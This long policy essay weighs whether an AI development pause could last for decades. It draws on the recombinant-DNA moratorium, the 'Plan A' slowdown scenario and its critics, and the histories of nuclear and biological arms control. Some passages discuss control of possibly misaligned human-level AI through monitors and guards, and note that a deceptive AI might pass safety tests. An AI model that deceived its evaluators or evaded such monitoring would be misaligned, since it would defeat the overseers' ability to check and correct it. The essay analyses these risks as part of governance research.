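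In 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type made self-copying pieces of DNA that carried antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other joined self-copying DNA to the DNA of animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Researchers complied. About six months later, in February 1975, some 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume. Their main principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. A few especially dangerous experiments remained off limits.

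In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research that set four levels of laboratory containment. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH funding. The day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on the research that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Between 1976 and 1979, Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research and passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

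The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, especially for work with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, because no such experiment had caused harm. That was real evidence, and decades of further research have supported it. But many people also had other reasons to want looser rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at a 1973 meeting, the Yale scientist Francis Black complained that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. Researchers also hoped to use engineered bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. The NIH funded most of the research it regulated, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, thought it so urgent to let the work proceed that he issued the guidelines before anyone had finished a study of their environmental effects. Because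 the evidence and the interests both favored looser rules, we can't tell from this case which would have decided the outcome if they had conflicted.

Asilomar is also a poor model for a long halt on AI. The biologists stopped for months, and the evidence that later justified looser rules came from doing the experiments in secure laboratories. An extended pause on AI forbids the experiment that would settle whether looser rules are safe, and if the pause's supporters are right about superintelligence, that experiment would be too dangerous to run. One funder could discipline most of the biologists, whereas the leading AI companies have plenty of their own money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists organised Asilomar. They did not have to convince rival governments that nobody was cheating.

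The 1979 revision lowered the safety requirements and made the universities and institutes where the researchers worked responsible for interpreting and enforcing them. AI companies would probably ask for the same arrangement, and after ten years without accidents under a ban, they too could cite that record.

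## Plan A: a slowdown with an end date

Biologists in the 1970s gathered their evidence for looser rules by continuing most experiments in secure laboratories. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes something similar for AI. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the meantime, researchers study increasingly capable models inside inspected data centres. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American leaders choose wisely, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat if it benefits them.

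The group calls an open-ended halt, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, Plan S. A co-author of Plan A wrote in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better". The two camps disagree mainly about how long a deal can last and what to do with the time it provides.

### Why the plan aims for 2040

Plan A assumes that any deal between the US and China will eventually break down, so it aims to finish the dangerous part first. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives four reasons for the hurry in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Arms control treaties between rivals tend to collapse. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might need a little over a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Chips and algorithms also keep improving,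 so a dangerous model might one day need only the hardware of a university department. Waiting also prolongs people's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

Some of these reasons count less against MIRI's draft than others do. The draft would restrict research and could limit chip production, and these measures might keep small machines harmless for decades if governments enforced them. But nothing in the draft makes the US and China more likely to stay on good terms for thirty years.

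### Counting the chips

In the scenario, alarming incidents in the late 2020s convince an American president that nobody can control AI while the US is racing China. China accepts joint rules because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. For about six months in 2029, companies stop all large-scale AI research while the two governments negotiate and set up inspections.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move them all into licensed data centres that auditors from both sides can enter. Alexander says they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, say about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and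 monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

That is cheap, but the technology is not ready. Alexander expects its development to take one or two years. The scheme includes regularly wiping the memory of a rack of chips and proving that nothing remains, so that nobody can slowly train a forbidden model there. In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

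China could still hide some chips. Plan A estimates that the amount would likely be between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. In a branch of the story where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in the middle of Scher and colleagues' range for chips already smuggled into the country. A reader asked why this project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in one. An author replied that the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, so the covert project would have about a two-hundredth of the computing power used for that research.

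### Who sets the limits

According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies while the others checked what those companies were doing. There would be no global regulator. The US and China would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and the same rate. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little say in the decisions.

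Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government calling one another constantly, instead of two delegations signing a treaty and going home. These officials could adjust the ceiling much faster than MIRI's Council could amend a treaty, but they would have fewer rules to fall back on when they disagreed. The subtitle of *AI 2040* calls the plan a deal, and a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no procedures for making decisions.

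A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion described how regulating algorithms this way might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics notice that the company's model seems slightly smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. The responsible American agency has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle. By the time it talks to India, companies in Europe and the US have copied the method. A month later, researchers find signs that the method may make models more inclined to deceive their developers, but the president is busy with a war in the Middle East and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a test score. The reader guessed that such regulation would slow progress by at most a factor of two. The story shows why many supporters of a halt would rather regulate chips, which officials can find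 and count.

### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, companies would have to make almost all their AI research public, including code and experiments. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and test unfinished models there. Only a few things would stay secret, most importantly the models' parameters, because a covert project could use them and criminals could alter them to remove the models' safeguards.

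The plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second, to prevent theft of a model's parameters. At that rate, a thief could copy a model of about one terabyte, the size of the largest open-weight models of 2026, in twelve days. Alexander says that theft over the network would take decades, but that would be true only of models several hundred times larger. The public would receive a copy of everything that left, so a thief would also have to disguise the parameters as something else.

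The authors want this much openness mainly because it would help governments and companies make better decisions. Outside experts could check a company's safety claims, which would otherwise be left to a few officials who depend on the company for information. Their second reason is that openness would make it much harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by secretly choosing the values they train into AIs. The authors also expect companies to have less reason to look for better algorithms, since rivals could copy them at once. A critic replied that academics have always been eager to publish and that being first is still an advantage. One author largely accepted this on a podcast, saying that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

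MIRI's draft would do nearly the opposite and make it illegal to publish research on better training methods. Plan A estimates that about 67% of new algorithmic knowledge would leak to covert projects under its policy, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. It accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. This is a reasonable choice if the deal has served its purpose by 2040. If the deal has to last until 2060, the leaks matter more, since each new algorithm makes hidden chips more useful.

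### Holding AI at the human level

After 2030, developers would improve models mainly by using more computing power, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop at AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. They would not assume that these systems were aligned, so they would rely on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Guards would search everyone who left the data centres, AIs from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour, and people would investigate whatever the AIs reported. Plan A predicts that this would work at the human level but not against a superintelligence.

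Billions of these AIs would then work on alignment, which is where Plan A differs most from a halt. MIRI's draft would have human researchers study models that are already fairly old. Plan A would give them far more help and let them test their ideas on much stronger systems, but it would also keep the world close to the danger for years. On the scenario's default path, AI would go from this level to superintelligence in two months if nobody held it back.

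Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. The world economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Alexander says the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. No economy has come close to these forecasts, but even a small part of that growth would give voters a reason to support the deal.

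In about 2040, once people are sure the human-level AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over things like nuclear weapons. Presidents and parliaments still make policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Aligned AIs could also keep the rules on AI development in force after a change of government. The scenario moves on to superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander thinks there would be no need to hurry at this point, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

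The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative to the plan worse. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between 4% and 17%.

### The threat to destroy data centres

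A breakdown is more dangerous if the deal has let computing power grow, because a new race would start with many more chips. Kokotajlo wants any breakdown to leave everyone roughly where they were before the deal. The plan would do this through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), which resembles an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for countries to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects.

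The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If China caught the US cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The host countries would get money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. When a reader objected that Mongolia's electricity grid is much too small, an author replied that the builders would also put up new power stations.

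Each country could also keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Each would therefore have about the same share of the world's chips after the destruction as before the deal, though both would have learned a lot about algorithms in the meantime.

### Dry tinder

The fullest objection to all this is in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The authors of Plan A estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson applies this to the growth in their own scenario, which gives the following figures for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

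| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | the same | the same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | about 15 hours |

The last row extrapolates a rough estimate over four orders of magnitude, and some steps in AI research may take time no matter how many chips are available. But even if the explosion took ten times longer than estimated, it would be over in about a week.

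New algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and governments then ban the ones that look too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could use all the banned algorithms at once. Plan A also deliberately helps other companies and countries catch up, so more and more of them could start an explosion.

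This makes the pause unstable, because a government that fears a rival might gain superintelligence within a week is tempted to move first. It also makes a breakdown worse than if there had been no deal. How much worse depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is coming anyway and has a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it faster changes little. If a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion and the risk was only 10%, Plan A could raise that risk dramatically.

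Davidson doubts that MACD would solve the problem, partly because it requires such a fast response. If the inspectors take several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion may already be over. The cheat might also have copied the new model and its algorithms to a safe place before the bombs fell, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. He expects that a government with millions of expert-level AIs could probably find weaknesses in the monitoring system. It could secretly disable the switches in its chips and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder still. If Europe put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the US could not destroy them all without Chinese help.

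His greatest worry is that the victim would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under MACD the same fear would protect the side that broke the deal. If the US cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the US would destroy China's. China would suffer a certain and enormous loss and might still lose the race.

China might even end up worse off if it carried out the threat. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and the US 35%, a ratio of roughly one to two. The chips in storage are split 8% to 80%, so after the destruction the ratio would be one to ten. By the same figures, the US would gain a much larger relative lead by destroying China's data centres, so its threat is more believable than China's, which makes the deterrent a weak basis for a deal between equals.

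A country that broke the deal could soon replace its chips if it still had its chip factories, and could soon replace the factories if it had billions of robots. Plan A therefore keeps factories and robots in special zones so that the other side can destroy them as well as the data centres. By the late 2030s, those zones would contain most of the physical economy. A president would have to order them destroyed within hours, on the advice of inspectors who might be wrong, when most citizens depended on what the machines produced. Americans would elect a president twice between the start of the deal and 2040, and either winner might believe in the danger less strongly than the president who signed. Even a convinced president might want a few days to think, and Davidson warns that such a delay could be fatal.

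He suggests that governments could let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the delay, but also the last chance to stop a false alarm from wrecking both countries' economies.

### How the authors answer

Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of Plan A, and MACD is the plan's main answer to it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, writes that building more data centres makes sense only if scaling quickly has a large benefit and both verification and MACD are reliable. He also lists Davidson's criticism as a subject for further research and accepts that a version of Plan A that limited chips instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

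The two sides largely agree on the logic but disagree about the odds. Davidson would begin by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. He admits that algorithms leak, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that do not. But governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas they would find it very hard to tear down data centres they had already built. Davidson has the stronger argument if the pause may have to last much longer than planned.

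Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. By 2040 China would have nearly caught up in chips and fully caught up in published algorithms, so it would start any new race in a much better position than it is in today. He fears a Chinese victory could end in a worldwide dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

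### Which plan has more of an exit

The paper argues against Plan S because it would probably end by accident. According to the paper, even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race would then resume in worse conditions. It argues that the best versions of Plan S allow for this by stopping development for several years and then resuming on safer terms.

Whether a thirty-year halt must end in a sudden jump depends largely on chips. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years and spending stays level. After thirty years the world would have about 4,000 times as much computing power, and by the rule in Plan A, an intelligence explosion would be over 300 times faster. A halt that ignored hardware would build up almost as much potential for a sudden jump as Plan A does by 2040. Freezing chip production and chip research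 would remove this part of the jump, but unused ideas for better algorithms could still accumulate.

One reader asked in the AI Futures Project discussion why governments with enough resolve for Plan A would not destroy the chip factories and their equipment. The reader expected rebuilding to take ten to twenty years, long enough to revive a deal that had failed. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more dangerous. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little in a world full of data centres, but in a world without them it might be a few years from superintelligence while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

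The reader was not convinced, arguing that chips mostly fail after about five years of use and that a covert project could not buy new ones. Spies would probably find the project, and governments that had blown up their own factories would readily bomb someone else's. The reader added that a hidden superintelligence would have few robots and data centres to take over, whereas one under Plan A would have billions of robots. The author said that their model of covert projects did not clearly favour either side.

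The other dispute is about how people would use thirty years. One reader proposed raising human intelligence, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The author answered that raising the whole population by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would take at least forty years even if everything went quickly, because most people would wait until the first enhanced children had grown up. Smarter people might also build superintelligence sooner, as many smart people at AI companies are already trying to do. Another reader hoped that a century of ordinary progress would make the great powers as friendly as France and Germany are now.

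Plan A offers a more concrete way to solve alignment, which is to have billions of AIs work on it, but no clearer rule for deciding when they have succeeded. Under either plan, somebody has to judge that an AI is safe to trust before anyone can test it with real power, and a deceptive AI might pass every test until then. The 2040 date comes from a story, and the deal has no clause that would end the limits that year.

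### If alignment is still unsolved in 2040

Rodriguez and Cox write that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely. According to a reply in the AI Futures Project discussion, events would then follow a similar course "stretched out over more years". If control turned out not to work on human-level AI, governments would have to stop at a lower capability level where it did work.

Neither answer explains how the deal would survive the extra years. By 2040 the deal would have lasted about as long as the authors expect a halt to last before it collapses, and most of their reasons for hurrying would apply to it too. They do expect one danger, covert projects, to shrink. One author said that by 2040 better monitoring and reliable lie detectors could make governments very confident that no such project existed, and put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stays at the human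 level.

Meanwhile, the computing power that could be used for rapid AI development would keep growing. At the scenario's late-2030s pace, it would multiply by about a hundred again in another ten years. Governments could stop building data centres, but the citizen's dividend is tied to the amount of computing power. A freeze would therefore also stop everyone's income from rising, which voters without jobs might not accept for long.

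Alexander's willingness to wait until 2100 does not help here, because he assumes that trustworthy AIs are already in charge of enforcement. If alignment is unsolved, human governments must still handle it. If they discovered only in 2040 that control was failing, moving to a safer level would mean switching off the systems that did nearly all the country's work.

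## Nuclear and biological weapons treaties after fifty years

No government has yet tried to enforce decades-long limits on AI, but two treaties against weapons of mass destruction have been in force for more than fifty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1975. Almost every country belongs to both. The NPT has inspectors and the BWC has none, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspection can achieve over decades.

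### The nuclear bargain

The NPT treats its members unequally. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They must not help anyone else get them, and they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

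The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons are not building any. Under its safeguards, a country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice if enough for one bomb goes missing, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they try to notice within about a month.

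The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, because Italy and some other countries did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. In 1995 the members could decide by majority to make it permanent or to extend it for one or more fixed periods, but they could not let it lapse at once. They made it permanent without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger reviews every five years and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

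An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. It gives doubtful governments a trial period, but no single member can end the treaty when the period is over. The NPT's members were also lucky with the date. If they had chosen another 25 years, the next decision would have come in 2020, between two review conferences that ended in deadlock. But when the treaty became permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons lost their best means of pressing the others to disarm, and many of them still resent it.

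### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By the 1980s IAEA inspectors were visiting its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check its research reactor fuel, and they found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings there. Iraq had not declared this work, and in practice inspectors saw only what a country declared.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector and American satellite images led them to a secret programme to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines built around huge magnets. The US had used calutrons in the Second World War and then largely abandoned them as inefficient, so few Western experts were looking for them. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers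 fired over their heads. The inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to divert reactor fuel monitored by the IAEA and make a single bomb before anyone could react.

The scandal led to better rules six years later, in 1997, when the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. Under it, countries also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research plans. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Each country signs its own protocol with the IAEA, so the members never had to amend the NPT, which any of the five nuclear powers could have blocked. But a country can also decline to sign a protocol or stop applying it. Iran applied its protocol for some years and stopped in 2021.

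The IAEA was also lucky. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have had a bomb within a few years, and the inspectors would have kept counting reactor fuel at Tuwaitha.

### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in for the first time in 1992. Using methods adopted since Iraq, the inspectors soon found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images showed two places where it seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, which is a visit to a place the country has not declared. North Korea refused and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

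The NPT has almost the same withdrawal clause as MIRI's draft, but requires only three months' notice. After talks with the US, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

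After North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the Security Council expressed concern but did not impose sanctions until 2006. The treaty's members have never formally agreed whether North Korea is still one of them. It had run its reactor and separated some plutonium while a member, so it was much closer to a bomb when it left than a country starting from nothing. MIRI's rule that a departing country must give up its chips would address this problem if countries obeyed it, but North Korea is very unlikely to have handed over its plutonium because a treaty required it. The US had considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

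### Iran after the bombing

The US and Israel used force against Iran. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran's uranium enrichment and given inspectors more access, but the US left it in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

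The strikes, which the US joined, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and the uranium remains unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

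A new war that began in February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming his country for the end of inspections reversed cause and effect (Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were still debating an exit in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

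Bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left inspectors unable to account for the uranium Iran already had. An attack on a forbidden data centre under MIRI's draft could have a similar result. Some chips and copies of the models might survive elsewhere, and the attacked country would have a reason to keep inspectors away from them.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Iran was also a major reason the NPT's latest Review Conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Diplomats from 130 countries had debated for four weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The US insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

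The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without agreement. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015 the US blocked agreement over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Members had endorsed that aim in 1995 to help make the treaty permanent.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concluded that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even though members can't ignore them. But *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*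 (Khotcholava, 2026) also found lasting divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so leaving Iran out might not have been enough for agreement.

The members' failure to agree on a document does little immediate damage, because the treaty stays in force and inspections continue in other countries. But the members haven't agreed on any improvement at a review conference for sixteen years, and a compute cap that nobody could adjust for that long would probably be of very little use.

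### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. In 2026 there were nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The NPT is only part of the reason that far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than even Kennedy's lowest forecast. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the US pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and many governments would not have wanted them anyway. The treaty helped because a government considering them knew that inspectors would be watching, and could be fairly confident that its neighbours were not building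 them.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids all its members, including the great powers, to develop, make or keep biological weapons. Britain presented a draft in July 1969, a few months before President Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft would also have banned research on such weapons and allowed on-site inspections. The US and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

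A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Only Russia has done so. In 2022 it accused the US and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, and its proposal for an investigation received two of fifteen votes.

Biological weapons have not become widespread, though many commentators feared they would. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. No government openly claims to have biological weapons, so the ban has at least made them disreputable. But without inspections, nobody can be sure how many countries secretly have them, and one of the treaty's original sponsors cheated on an enormous scale.

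### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the BWC. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to hide much of the work. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its height, and that the defence ministry's own facilities employed another 15,000. No more than about 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site was civilian. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, perhaps because Davis's count includes garages and cover operations.

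Davis and Leitenberg also disagree about what the weapons could do. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of this and thinks the programme's bombs and spray tanks could reach Europe and China but not most of the US. He describes at least seven factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year if a major war seemed likely. An inspector who looked only for stockpiles would have missed this capacity.

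Suspicion may have encouraged the Soviet cheating. According to Davis, the Soviet Union did not believe the US would be so foolish as to give up biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. Washington ended the deception in mid-1971, shortly before the Soviet expansion. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages had not affected the Soviet decision to expand. But without inspections, the US had no good way to prove that it had ended its programme.

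Davis recalls that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks on biological weapons, cut budgets and lost their experts to retirement or other jobs. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Even after this, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". Monitoring of an AI pause could weaken in the same way, since a government that believes the danger has passed has little reason to pay people to look for it.

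Strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain. The American and British governments then raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but he left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, then let the negotiations drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. The Soviet and then Russian governments broke the Biological Weapons Convention for at least 17 years, and nobody outside Russia knows for certain when, or whether, they completely stopped.

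### How rarely people talk

The Soviet case is evidence against relying on whistleblowers. In the earlier example, a secret AI project with 100 people had a 95% chance of exposure within thirty years. If Biopreparat and the military facilities employed half their peak number on average between 1973 and Pasechnik's defection, they produced one decisive informer in about 500,000 person-years of work. At that rate, the AI project's chance of exposure within thirty years would be less than 1%.

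One defection is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and the KGB closely watched people who knew secrets. An AI researcher in a more open country would find it easier to talk, and rewards might help. But a covert project would probably be in a closed country, with staff who believed they were defending their country.

### Why the BWC never got inspectors

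In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible ways to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events. The next year, members set up a group to draft a legally binding agreement (presentation by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2023). By 2001 the group had a draft of about 200 pages. The US rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Several other governments also had objections, and the talks ended.

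The American argument was partly right. A plant that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and its owner can clean it quickly. After 1991 UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, yet they needed four years to get the government to admit it had produced biological weapons. But they did get the admission, and regular inspections would have made a large secret network like Biopreparat difficult to run.

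BWC members took up the subject again in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, including parts settled informally. They still disagreed about export controls, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The US had also questioned whether any verification should be legally binding.

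The draft would set up another working group to discuss inspections, without creating any. Many countries have suggested 20 days of meetings a year, according to CBW Events. The final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if members failed to agree. A Review Conference follows in 2027, and the next is not due until 2032.

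Scandals in the early 1990s discredited the enforcement of both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but only the nuclear treaty gained new rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had staff, a budget and a board that could approve a stronger protocol and then sign up countries one at a time. The BWC had no such organisation, and its members tried to agree on new rules as a group. MIRI's draft agreement on AI would create a technical body like the IAEA's, but the US and China could each veto a permanent change to the limits.

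### What inspectors needed from spies

Inspectors rarely discovered a secret programme entirely on their own:

| Programme | What exposed it | What inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1989 | A defector | Nothing, since there were none |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons, 1991 | A defector and American satellite images | Found the equipment and destroyed much of it |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | IAEA samples and American satellite images | Showed that the declaration was false |
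| Iraqi biological weapons, 1995 | Import records and a defector | Worked out much of the programme from the records |
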